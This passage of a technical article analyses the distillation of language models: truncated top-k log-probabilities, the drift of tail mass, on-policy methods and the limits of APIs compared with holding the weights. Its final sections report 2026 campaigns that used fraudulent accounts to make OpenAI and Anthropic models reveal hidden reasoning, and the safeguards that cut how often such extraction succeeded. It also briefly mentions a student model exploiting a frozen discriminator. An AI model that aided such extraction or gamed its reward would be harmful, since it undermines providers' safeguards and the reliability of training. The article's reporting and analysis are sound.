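The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the teacher alone determines which tokens are on the list, the renormalised loss depends only on the differences between the student's logits for those tokens. A list of k tokens has k − 1 independent differences, so for a student with a hidden dimension of 2,048, a list of 64 constrains at most 63 directions in the hidden state. Moving the hidden state in any of the other 1,985 or more directions leaves the loss unchanged but usually changes the tail mass. A list of 20 leaves at least 2,029 directions free.

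Khanbayov and Kurban checked this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student, at 256 positions in real text. Two or three parts in 10¹⁵ of the loss gradient lay in the free directions, which is rounding error. They also calculated the gradient of the student's tail mass, and 32% of it lay in the free directions at k = 64, compared with 17% at k = 256 and 0.3% at k = 1,024.

The tail mass can still move during training, because all positions share the same parameters and an update for one position affects the others. The theorem means that the loss does not correct this movement. The free directions also differ from one position to the next. With k = 64 and a hidden dimension of 2,048, generally no direction is free at every position once there are about 33 positions. So the theorem doesn't prove that a whole training run must leave the tail mass wrong.

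The second theorem gives the part of the gradient that the loss omits:

∇L = ∇L(S) + m(q)·Δ(q) − m(p)·Δ(p)

- S is the set of kept tokens.
- L is the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, and L(S) is the renormalised version on the kept tokens.
- ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's final hidden state.
- m(q) and m(p) are the tail masses of the teacher and the student.
- Δ(q) is the average row of the student's output projection layer over the kept tokens minus the average over all other tokens, with both averages weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Δ(p) is the same difference weighted by the student's probabilities.

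Training on the truncated list uses only the first term, ∇L(S), which is zero for student B. The student's tail tokens have the same proportions as the teacher's, so Δ(q) and Δ(p) are equal, and the omitted part of the gradient is (0.2 − 0.6)·Δ = −0.4·Δ. Full distillation would move the hidden state opposite to this gradient, toward the rows of the kept tokens, raising their probabilities. Unlike the first theorem, this equation still holds exactly when summed over all positions.

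### Why the tail mass tends to rise

Suppose the distiller keeps two tokens. The student gives them 64% and 16%, leaving 20% for the tail, while the teacher considers them equally likely. Renormalised over the two tokens, the student's probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the target is 50% each. The gradients on their logits are +0.3 and −0.3, so a step of size 1 lowers the first logit by 0.3 and raises the second by the same amount. Before normalisation over the full vocabulary, the two tokens' values change from 64 and 16 to about 47 and 22, while the tail stays at 20. The two tokens' total falls because the first started with more probability, so normalisation raises the tail's share from 20% to 22.5%.

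Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, derive the general condition for the tail mass to rise under the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. Roughly, the tail mass rises if the kept tokens that the student favours differ from those the teacher favours. This is more likely when the student is much weaker than the teacher. Their derivation treats each logit as a separate parameter, so they offer it as an explanation and not a guarantee.

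Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 steps on the probabilities of a teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, using either the teacher's top 256 tokens or its full distribution. The table shows how much probability the student gave to tokens outside the teacher's top 256. The teacher gave them 2.2%.

| Teacher's probabilities used | Before training | After distillation alone | After distillation plus training on the actual next token |
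|---|---|---|---|
| Top 256, renormalised | 5.0% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Full distribution | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The top-256 student was still moving away from the teacher when training stopped. Adding training on the actual next token removed about three quarters of the difference between the two students. Most of the excess probability went to common word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which are plausible at many positions but seldom the most likely token.

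Shorter lists gave larger errors. After distillation alone, the average gap between the student's and teacher's tail mass was 0.279 at k = 16, 0.143 at k = 64 and 0.057 at k = 256. The gap shrinks partly because a longer list leaves less probability in the tail. A customer who renormalised an API's 20 logprobs would probably get a gap close to the one at k = 16.

### How many log-probabilities determine the distribution

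Someone who knows the teacher's output layer can in principle calculate the full distribution from d + 1 logprobs, using the algebra that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban measured how sharp this threshold is on seven open models. They kept the teacher's top k tokens, solved for the hidden state, rebuilt the distribution, and compared it with the real one at 64 positions. The third column gives the smallest k at which the median KL divergence fell below one millionth of a nat.

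| Teacher | Hidden dimension, d | Smallest sufficient k | (d + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,049 | 102 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 2,561 | 128 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 3,841 | 192 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 205 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 | 205 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 5,121 | 256 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 410 |

On all seven models, d + 1 logprobs were enough. The two Llama models passed the test at k = d because their error there was already tiny, though not zero. The researchers didn't test smaller k on the Gemma models, which apply an extra function to their logits that rules out the usual solution below d + 1.

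The listed distillation studies kept between 10 and 128 tokens, 14 to 512 times fewer than their teachers' thresholds. An API that returns 20 tokens would provide 102 to 410 times fewer than the thresholds of these seven models, as the last column shows.

An approximate answer takes somewhat fewer logprobs. For Llama 3.1 8B, using 90% of d logprobs gave a median error of 0.0001 nats, which would hardly matter to a student model. But 90% of d is still about 3,700 logprobs. With 256 logprobs from Qwen3-1.7B, the error was 0.485 nats.

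The threshold applies to a single position in isolation. A token missing from the list at one position will appear in the lists at others, and a student trains on all of them. So a list of 20 tokens can't give the teacher's exact distribution after a given sentence, but training on many such lists may still produce a student that predicts that distribution fairly well.

### The cost in off-policy training

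Khanbayov and Kurban measured the effect on quality with perplexity, which is e raised to the student's average loss on the actual next token. Lower perplexity is better. On text outside the training set, Llama 3.2 1B reached a perplexity of 12.150 when it learned from the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B's top 256 tokens, and 11.656 when it learned from full distributions rebuilt from saved hidden states. The difference in loss is about 0.04 nats per token.

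The student's size made a bigger difference than k. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and k = 64, the KL divergence from teacher to student was 0.430 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.825 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Raising k to 1,024 reduced the smaller student's divergence only to 0.731. A distiller who can train a larger student would gain more from that than from a longer list of probabilities.

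With 1,024 tokens, truncation sometimes gave better results than full distributions.

| Teacher and student | Perplexity, full distribution | Perplexity, top 1,024 | Teacher's median probability outside the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 1B | 14.275 | 15.417 | 1.21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1B | 11.680 | 11.718 | 0.24% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, 360M | 12.558 | 12.569 | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6B | 18.615 | 18.336 | 0.06% |
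| Qwen3-4B, 1.7B | 13.885 | 13.747 | 0.04% |

Full distributions helped most with the Gemma teacher, which leaves the most probability outside its top 1,024 tokens. They made the students of both Qwen3 teachers slightly worse. Students that learned from a live teacher's full distributions did equally badly, so the saved hidden states didn't cause this. The Qwen3 teachers leave little probability outside the top 1,024, which explains why the full distribution added little, but not why it did harm. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, longer lists also failed to help student models on MMLU-Pro, where about 4 or 16 tokens worked best.

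Each of these short runs covered about a million tokens (500 steps of four 512-token passages), compared with the 10 billion in Anshumann and colleagues' pre-training experiments. A longer run might reduce the differences or let the tail drift further.

### The cost in on-policy training

Truncation did far more damage when the student trained on text it had generated itself. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen3-0.6B this way, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and no additional training on actual next tokens. They split the test positions in half by the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The table shows the student's KL divergence from the teacher over the full vocabulary.

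| Positions | Top 100 | Full distribution | Increase from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy (teacher confident) | 0.451 | 0.418 | 8% |
| High entropy (teacher uncertain) | 4.030 | 0.595 | 578% |

The top 100 tokens hold nearly all of the teacher's probability when it is confident, but much more falls outside them when it is uncertain. On-policy training can also reinforce an error in the tail, because a student that gives the tail too much probability samples more unlikely tokens and then has to continue from them.

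Huang and Wei observed this feedback with 16 renormalised tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. The student's tail mass rose to about 0.6, and the teacher's tail mass on the student's text rose to about 0.5 as the text became harder to continue sensibly. Across saved versions of the student, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from above 70% to below 20% as tail mass increased. The problem was worse with longer answers and smaller values of k, and it didn't appear when the student was close to the teacher in ability.

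### Predictions that failed

Khanbayov and Kurban wrote down several predictions before running their experiments, and two were wrong. They expected long training to bring the gradient of the truncated loss to zero while the full gradient levelled off above zero. Over 5,000 steps, the truncated gradient fell from 0.162 to about 0.134 and stayed there, while the full gradient rose from 0.152 to 0.173. Because the truncated gradient never reached zero, the experiment couldn't show what happens when it does.

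The other failed prediction was meant to explain why published studies disagree about truncation. The researchers expected short lists to work best when a teacher ranks its unlikely tokens inconsistently from one text to another, because those tokens' probabilities would be mostly noise. They tested this on instruction data, web text and conversations with tool calls. The longest list in these tests, 1,024 tokens, gave the lowest KL divergence in every case, however consistent the rankings were. Extending the list to 2,048 and then 4,096 tokens reduced the divergence further, but by less than 1% in total.

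That result doesn't contradict the studies in which short lists did well on benchmarks, because KL divergence measures fidelity and benchmarks mostly measure accuracy.

### Whether renormalisation helps

In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about renormalisation. In their on-policy experiments, the list combined the student's top 10 tokens with the teacher's top 10. Training without renormalisation was unstable and gave worse students. They argue that renormalisation stops a student from lowering its loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list.

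The twelve-token example shows what is right and wrong in that argument. The table gives the loss for three students that match the teacher's proportions on the kept tokens but differ in tail mass, which should be 20%. In each row, training favours the student with the lowest loss.

| Loss | Tail mass 5% | Tail mass 20% | Tail mass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on kept tokens, not renormalised | −0.14 | 0 | 0.55 |
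| Reverse KL on kept tokens, not renormalised | 0.16 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Either KL, renormalised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL with all other tokens counted as one | 0.14 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL with all other tokens counted as one | 0.09 | 0 | 0.38 |

The second row shows the loophole that Liu and colleagues describe. Without renormalisation, the reverse KL divergence they used rewards a student for moving probability off the list. The loss is lowest when the student gives each kept token only 37% of the teacher's probability. The first row shows the opposite bias, which produced the overconfident students in Anshumann and colleagues' experiments. Renormalisation removes both incentives but leaves the tail mass unconstrained, so a student with a tail mass of 60% gets the same loss as one that matches the teacher.

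Khanbayov and Kurban therefore accept the experimental result but reject the explanation that renormalisation redistributes the lost probability. Their proof covers lists chosen by the teacher, so it doesn't fully apply to Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the list also depends on the student. When Khanbayov and Kurban tried that kind of list, the gap in tail mass was 0.200, compared with 0.327 for the teacher's top 10 alone. The combined list includes the student's own likely tokens, which most need correcting.

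The results of Liu and colleagues also offer only weak support for renormalised lists. They compared these lists with a simpler method that uses only the teacher's logprob for the token the student wrote. The simpler method averaged 31.6% over six mathematics and coding tests for a small student, compared with 29.9% for the lists, and 45.8% compared with 44.6% for a larger student.

### What an API customer can correct

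The problem with tail mass comes from discarding information that API customers have. An API's logprobs are not renormalised, so a customer can calculate the teacher's tail mass by subtracting the listed probabilities from one. The customer can then train the student to match it using Anshumann and colleagues' ghost token, which stands for all unlisted tokens. With this token, the loss in the last two rows of the table is lowest at the correct tail mass.

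This removes the freedom in the first theorem, because the loss now changes with the student's tail mass. It also shrinks the missing part of the gradient in the second theorem to

m(q)·(t(p) − t(q))

Here t(p) and t(q) are the average output-layer rows of the tail tokens, weighted by the student's and the teacher's probabilities. For student B the two averages are equal, so the ghost token would supply the whole correction. In general, the student still can't learn from this loss how the teacher divides the tail among individual tokens. The d + 1 threshold also remains, because one extra number makes little difference when thousands are missing.

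Huang and Wei tested the same remedy in on-policy training, with 16 listed tokens and one token for the tail. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Student | Written token only | Top 16, renormalised | Top 16 and tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.2% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

As Liu and colleagues also found, the renormalised list did worse than the single written token. Adding the tail mass made the list the best of the three methods, although its lead was small for Qwen3-1.7B. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, two listed tokens and the tail token scored 30.4%, compared with 30.9% for 32 listed tokens. If the tail mass is known, a limit of 20 listed tokens hardly seems to matter for this kind of task.

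Huang and Wei also tested how much the information missing from the tail token matters. Whenever the student wrote an unlisted token, they corrected the loss using the teacher's probability for that token, so that the loss equals the full reverse KL divergence on average. Mathematics scores rose from 53.6% to 54.4% for one pair of models and by less than 0.1 points for another, so how the teacher divides probability among the unlisted tokens had little effect on them. Huang and Wei used students of up to eight billion parameters and caution against assuming that the results hold for much larger ones.

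### A missing token that changes the whole answer

A token can be important even when the teacher gives it almost no probability. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, studied models that can either reply to a user or call a tool, such as a flight-booking service. The model begins a call by writing a special token. The researchers trained a student based on Qwen3.5-9B with two teachers, one for examples that need a tool call and one for examples that need a reply. Each teacher supplied the probabilities of its top 32 tokens, which the loss renormalised.

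The reply teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token on only 0.4% of 500 test prompts. The token's median rank was about 236, and even the top 256 left it out on nearly half of the prompts. As a result, the reply teacher almost never directly trained the student to avoid the token, which the tool teacher trained it to write. The student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases that needed a reply.

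Shen and colleagues then added the missing token to the reply teacher's list, with its exact logit.

| List used for training | Unnecessary calls | Necessary calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Tool-call token added at the first position of each reply | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Tool-call token added at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Teacher's top 32 and student's top 32 combined | 7.4% | 87.0% |

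Adding the token only at the start of the reply had little effect, because the student wrote a few words and then called the tool. Adding it at every position prevented most unnecessary calls but also some necessary ones. Adding a different token of similar probability at every position reduced unnecessary calls only to 13.3%, so the longer list does not explain the difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, too, the reply teacher's top 256 never included the token that starts a tool call.

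Combining the two models' lists gave a better balance, but it requires the teacher's logits for tokens that the student chooses, which OpenAI's customers have had no direct way to request since March 2024. Those customers could probably correct much of the error with the tail mass alone. If the student gives the tool-call token 10% where a reply is needed, the student's tail mass is at least 10%, while the teacher's is 0.01%. With a ghost token, the gradient on the tool-call token's logit is then at least 0.0999, almost the same as the 0.1 from the full distribution. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and it might also suppress necessary tool calls, as adding the exact token did.

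The ghost token is less useful when the student gives an important token too little probability. Ghita and Desai's student models did not end their reasoning when the closing token was missing from the teacher's lists. The tail mass can show that the student should give more probability to unlisted tokens, but not which of 150,000 tokens should receive it. An API customer learns that the closing token should receive it only when the teacher generates that token.

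## What holders of the weights have that API users lack

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can compute the probability of any token after any text, so they never miss a tool-call token because it fell outside the top k. They can also score whole passages that the student wrote, read the teacher's hidden states and see the reasoning that commercial providers hide. A longer list of log-probabilities would give an API customer none of these last three abilities.

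### Training a student on its own text

When a student trained off-policy generates text, it has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes. If it makes an arithmetic error in the second line of a solution, its training data may not have included a third line that follows such an error. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to earlier work on imitation learning. That work showed that, in the worst case, the total harm from small imitation errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a text could quadruple it.

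On-policy distillation addresses this problem. Song and Zheng describe two versions from 2024, MiniLLM and GKD. In GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, the researcher chooses what share of the training text the student writes and which divergence to minimise. Several companies have since adopted on-policy distillation, including the developers of Qwen3 and GLM-5, according to Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They set out the basic procedure:

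1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response and produces its own distribution, q, at every position.
3. The training software compares q with the student's distribution, p, usually with the reverse KL divergence, Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), and adds up the results over the response.
4. The software updates the student to reduce this total, and the updated student writes the next batch of responses.

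The comparison can cover the whole vocabulary, a short list of tokens, or only the token y that the student generated. The last option uses the penalty log p(y) − log q(y). The table shows this penalty for the five-token teacher and a student that gives every token 20%.

| Token the student writes | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 64.1% | −1.16 |
| sofa | 23.6% | −0.16 |
| floor | 8.7% | 0.84 |
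| roof | 3.2% | 1.84 |
| moon | 0.4% | 3.84 |

The student generates each token equally often, so the average penalty is 1.04 nats, which is the reverse KL divergence. The penalty on a single token is therefore a noisy estimate of that divergence, but it is correct on average.

A penalty on one token doesn't show what the student should have written instead. If the student writes "moon", a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "moon" by 3.07 and raises each of the other four by 0.77, so "roof" gains as much as "mat". With the full distribution, the same step would raise "mat" by 0.44 and lower "roof" by 0.16. Song and Zheng point out that the logits of the unwritten tokens rise in proportion to the student's current probabilities. A token that the teacher favours but the student almost never writes therefore gets only a small direct increase.

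Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their student was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, scoring only the token the student wrote worked about as well as scoring the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens, although using 16 or 64 made training smoother. Scoring only the student's single most probable token was clearly worse.

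*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes the opposite position. It states that DeepSeek used full distributions because estimates from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable, but it gives no measurements to support this. The settings also differ. Li and colleagues used one teacher closely related to the student, while DeepSeek combined more than ten teachers into one student.

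Li and colleagues' result is encouraging for API customers because it suggests that on-policy training may need only one of the teacher's log-probabilities per position. It is compatible with the large on-policy losses that Khanbayov and Kurban found with truncated lists, because renormalising a list changes the student's training target, while using only the token the student wrote just adds noise.

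### One pass or a thousand calls

The holder of the weights can score a student's whole response in one pass. OpenAI's customers could do something similar until the company removed logprobs for prompt tokens in 2023.

If an API returns logprobs only for tokens it generates, a customer who wants the teacher's logprobs for a student's response has to make a separate call for each token, sending the prompt and the response up to that point and asking for one more token. With a 200-token prompt and a 1,000-token response, the first call sends 200 tokens and the last sends 1,199, for a total of 699,500 tokens over 1,000 calls. A holder of the weights runs the teacher once over about 1,200 tokens.

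The table extends this to a hypothetical training run of 200 steps, with 64 responses per step.

| | Responses of 1,000 tokens | Responses of 7,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with held weights | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Tokens read with held weights | 15 million | 92 million |
| API calls | 12.8 million | 89.6 million |
| Tokens sent to the API | 9 billion | 331 billion |
| Time at ten calls a second | 15 days | 104 days |

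At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens sent, the shorter responses would cost about $9,000 and the longer ones about $331,000. Long reasoning is especially expensive because the number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the response length. The customer can't collect the scores in advance, because the student changes after every step. With 1,000-token responses, each step would include an hour and 47 minutes of waiting for the API.

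The customer could reduce these figures by, for example, letting the teacher continue the student's text for several tokens and keeping the returned lists up to and including the first token on which the two models disagree. If they agree on 90% of tokens, a 1,000-token response needs about 100 calls. A provider may also charge less for text it has already processed. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing intermediate results on disk so that requests with the same beginning don't repeat the work. The customer could also score only some of the positions.

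A small on-policy run through an API is slow but possible if the API returns logprobs and can continue a partly written response. A chat interface may start a new message instead, so the returned probabilities would apply to a different position from the one the student reached.

The returned list may also omit the token the student wrote. This would be uncommon for similar models, since the tokens on both models' lists held 97% to 99% of the probability in experiments by Li and colleagues. But the omitted tokens are those to which the teacher assigns low probability, and these usually need the strongest correction. The customer would know only that the omitted token's probability is no higher than that of the last token on the list.

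Song and Zheng describe two methods, TT-OPD and ResOPD, that correct for unlisted tokens much as Huang and Wei did. The correction requires the teacher's exact probability for the unlisted token, which a holder of the weights can look up but OpenAI's customers can't request.

### When the teacher's scores stop helping

Scoring the student's text is useful only if the teacher can continue it well. Li and colleagues cut off the student's long mathematics solutions at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only two points higher. Training worked best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to instability late in training.

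A stronger teacher doesn't always help either. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. It didn't improve at all when trained with a seven-billion-parameter teacher instead, even though that model scored slightly higher.

In another experiment, the student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the seven-billion-parameter model. Distillation lowered the student's score to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. The student had moved closer to the teacher's way of reasoning but become less accurate, so access to a teacher's probabilities can increase fidelity while reducing accuracy.

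A weight holder can change the teacher. Two methods in the survey by Song and Zheng, SCOUT and Prep-OPD, train the teacher on partial texts written by the student so that it learns to recover from the student's mistakes. Direct-OPD compares a teacher's log-probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and transfers only the difference. This requires access to both versions of the teacher, and providers don't always offer the earlier one.

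An API customer can still prepare a student for on-policy training using only the teacher's text. Li and colleagues trained one student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy training and compared it with a student that began on-policy training immediately. The first student did better throughout training and finished ahead.

### On-policy training from text alone

Researchers have also developed on-policy methods for teachers that return no probabilities. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) requires such methods to extract useful guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to responses that the current student wrote.

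Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, do this with a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. They call the method Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. It works as follows:

1. Collect one response from the teacher for each prompt and train the student on this text for one pass through the data. Train the discriminator on the same prompts.
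2. Have the student write its own response to each prompt.
3. Have the discriminator give both responses a score, and train it to score the teacher's higher.
4. Use the score of the student's response as a reward in reinforcement learning, so that the student learns to write responses the discriminator can't distinguish from the teacher's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, updating the discriminator as the student improves.

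The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, generated 200,000 responses and was never given the student's text. GPT-4o graded the students' answers to held-out chat prompts against reference answers it had also generated.

| Student | Before distillation | Teacher's text only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
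| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat ordinary training on the teacher's text for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. On another prompt set, Dolly, ordinary training lowered the scores of all three Qwen students, while GAD raised them.

These results measure the quality of chat answers, which is weak evidence of whether a student matches the teacher's probabilities. The largest student scored higher than GPT-5-Chat, which got 51.7, but few people would conclude that it was the better model. Chi and colleagues also chose the saved version of each student partly by its GPT-4o score, which may have inflated the scores somewhat. GPT-5-Chat's weights are private, so they couldn't compare GAD with on-policy distillation from the teacher's full distributions.

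The discriminator gives a whole response a single number, which is much less detailed than a teacher's probabilities. It also has to keep learning, because when it was frozen in an experiment, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's.

Other text-only methods get feedback in different ways. ROPD, which Song and Zheng describe, compares the teacher's and student's responses, turns the differences into explicit criteria for each prompt and rewards the student for meeting them. A customer can also ask the teacher to grade answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a model's explanations of its grades can transfer reasoning ability to another model. According to *SODA* (2026), which proposes a partly on-policy method, most people who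 distil closed models still simply train on the teacher's text.

### Storing hidden states instead of probabilities

The holder of the weights can save the teacher's final hidden states, as in the telecom training run, and later use W to rebuild every logit exactly. Khanbayov and Kurban checked this in a 200-step training run with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. At every step, the student's loss was identical whether they calculated it from the running teacher or from saved hidden states.

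A hidden state takes 2d bytes at 16-bit precision. A top-k list takes 6k bytes by the same paper's accounting, because each entry needs a token number as well as a probability. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden state takes as much space as a list of about 1,365 tokens, which would still be far too short to determine the full distribution. A hidden state also lets the holder choose a different temperature, list length or divergence later, without running the teacher again.

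DeepSeek used hidden states in this way to train the V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one student. This replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used to train the previous generation. The loss is the weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from each specialist.

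The largest model in the family, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, a hidden dimension of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, its hidden state takes 14,336 bytes per position and its logits about 256,000, or 18 times as much. For a million tokens of text, that is 14 gigabytes compared with 256. The system saves space in several steps:

1. It keeps the teachers' weights in central storage and loads each teacher only when it has text to score.
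2. The teacher reads the student's text, and the system saves only the final hidden states.
3. The system sorts the training examples by teacher, so that it loads each teacher's output layer once per batch and never keeps more than one in a processor's memory.
4. During training, it multiplies the saved hidden states by that output layer to rebuild the logits, then calculates the exact KL divergence.

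The report describes the extra computation as negligible. To get the same information from a teacher of this width, an API customer would need 7,169 log-probabilities per position, about 358 times as many as a list of 20 provides. Others can also use existing software to train this way. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists KDFlow, which sends the teacher's hidden states to the student's training software and rebuilds the logits there.

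### Earlier layers and different tokenizers

A weight holder can also train the student to imitate the teacher's hidden states, including those of earlier layers. If the two models' hidden states differ in length, the weight holder must also train a conversion between them. Hidden states give the student more to learn from, but imitating them can also make it less accurate. In Song and Zheng's experiments with a method called LastOPD, students of a different size from the teacher eventually lost their accuracy, even as their converted hidden states grew more similar to the teacher's. Switching to the teacher's token probabilities partway through training helped these students, but continuing with hidden states worked better when the two models had a common origin.

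Token probabilities are harder to compare when the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. This is often the case when the student is built from an open model and the teacher is commercial. Suppose "symphony" is one token for the student but two for the teacher, "sym" and "phony". If the teacher gives "sym" a probability of 30%, and "phony" 90% after that, the word split this way has a probability of 27%. A holder of the weights can find the 90% figure by running the teacher on the text with "sym" added. An API customer would need another call, and "phony" would have to appear on the returned list.

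Even with the weights, a distiller can't always translate one model's whole distribution into the other's tokens. The 27% is a target for one token, but the student also needs targets for the alternatives. Song and Zheng describe BPM, a method that groups the teacher's probabilities by the bytes of text its tokens would produce. In one test on program code, BPM's exact targets for spaces made the student's indentation collapse until the researchers excluded those positions. In another study, adding scores for longer stretches of text to those for shared tokens worsened the results for all three pairs of models tested.

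Training on text avoids this difficulty because the student's own tokenizer can retokenize the teacher's text. GAD could therefore use Qwen and Llama students with a GPT-5-Chat teacher. DeepSeek's approach requires a shared vocabulary, which is easy to arrange when one company trains both the teachers and the student.

### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. Someone with the weights can read all of them and get the full probability distribution at each one. An API customer usually gets only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer can't train on about 95% of its output.

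Log-probabilities for the answer alone might mislead a student. After long reasoning, a teacher might give the correct number in a mathematics answer a probability of 99.9%. A student trained to match that probability without seeing the reasoning learns to assign high probability to an answer without learning how to work it out.

One alternative is to ask the teacher to explain more in its visible answer. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), the teacher writes a brief solution, then expands it in response to further queries, and the student learns from this text. The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers, without access to their weights, logits or hidden reasoning. Such explanations can teach a student how to solve a problem, but they may leave out the false starts and checks in the original reasoning.

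OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) examines how much the teacher's original reasoning adds. OpenAI trained students from the same pretrained model on two kinds of data. One contained what a user would normally see, namely final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. The other included the teacher's exact reasoning. The tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to the Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario, 2026).

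After this first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. The researchers then gave the students further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that after this, the student trained on visible content did better except when the students could use the largest amount of computation tested for their answers.

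One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning let both students develop their own ways of reasoning, so the second caught up. The first may have learned to reason at greater length, which would help only if it had enough computation to finish. The news reports don't settle this.

OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. The results partly support this, but they suggest that hiding the reasoning mostly delays a determined distiller. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping others from copying its models, and independent researchers can't repeat an internal study of private models.

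The experiment compared students trained on different text and did not test the value of probabilities. Someone with the weights could train on the exact reasoning and the full distribution at every token, and might gain more than either student did. A customer who somehow obtained the exact reasoning would still have only one token per position.

### What the 2026 distillation campaigns sought

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that outsiders had tried, sometimes successfully, to make their models reveal hidden reasoning. OpenAI described a campaign that began on 1 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI recorded 16,000 extraction requests, some of which may have failed, from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*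 adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July.

OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but said it wasn't clear whether one group was responsible for all of it. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days (also reported by Tom's Hardware).

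On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted 10- to 100-fold. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and accused another Chinese developer, Z.ai, of trying to distil Claude. In November, OpenAI said that one kind of extraction attack succeeded on average 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra.

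These news reports describe attempts to obtain text, especially the text of hidden reasoning, and none mentions log-probabilities. CNAS (2026), a paper from an American think tank, likewise describes distillation as prompting a model for outputs and using them to train another. Someone may still have collected log-probabilities, since companies may not disclose every detail of an attack. But according to the available user reports, OpenAI's API returned them only with reasoning turned off, so a campaign aimed at its models' reasoning would have had to rely on text.
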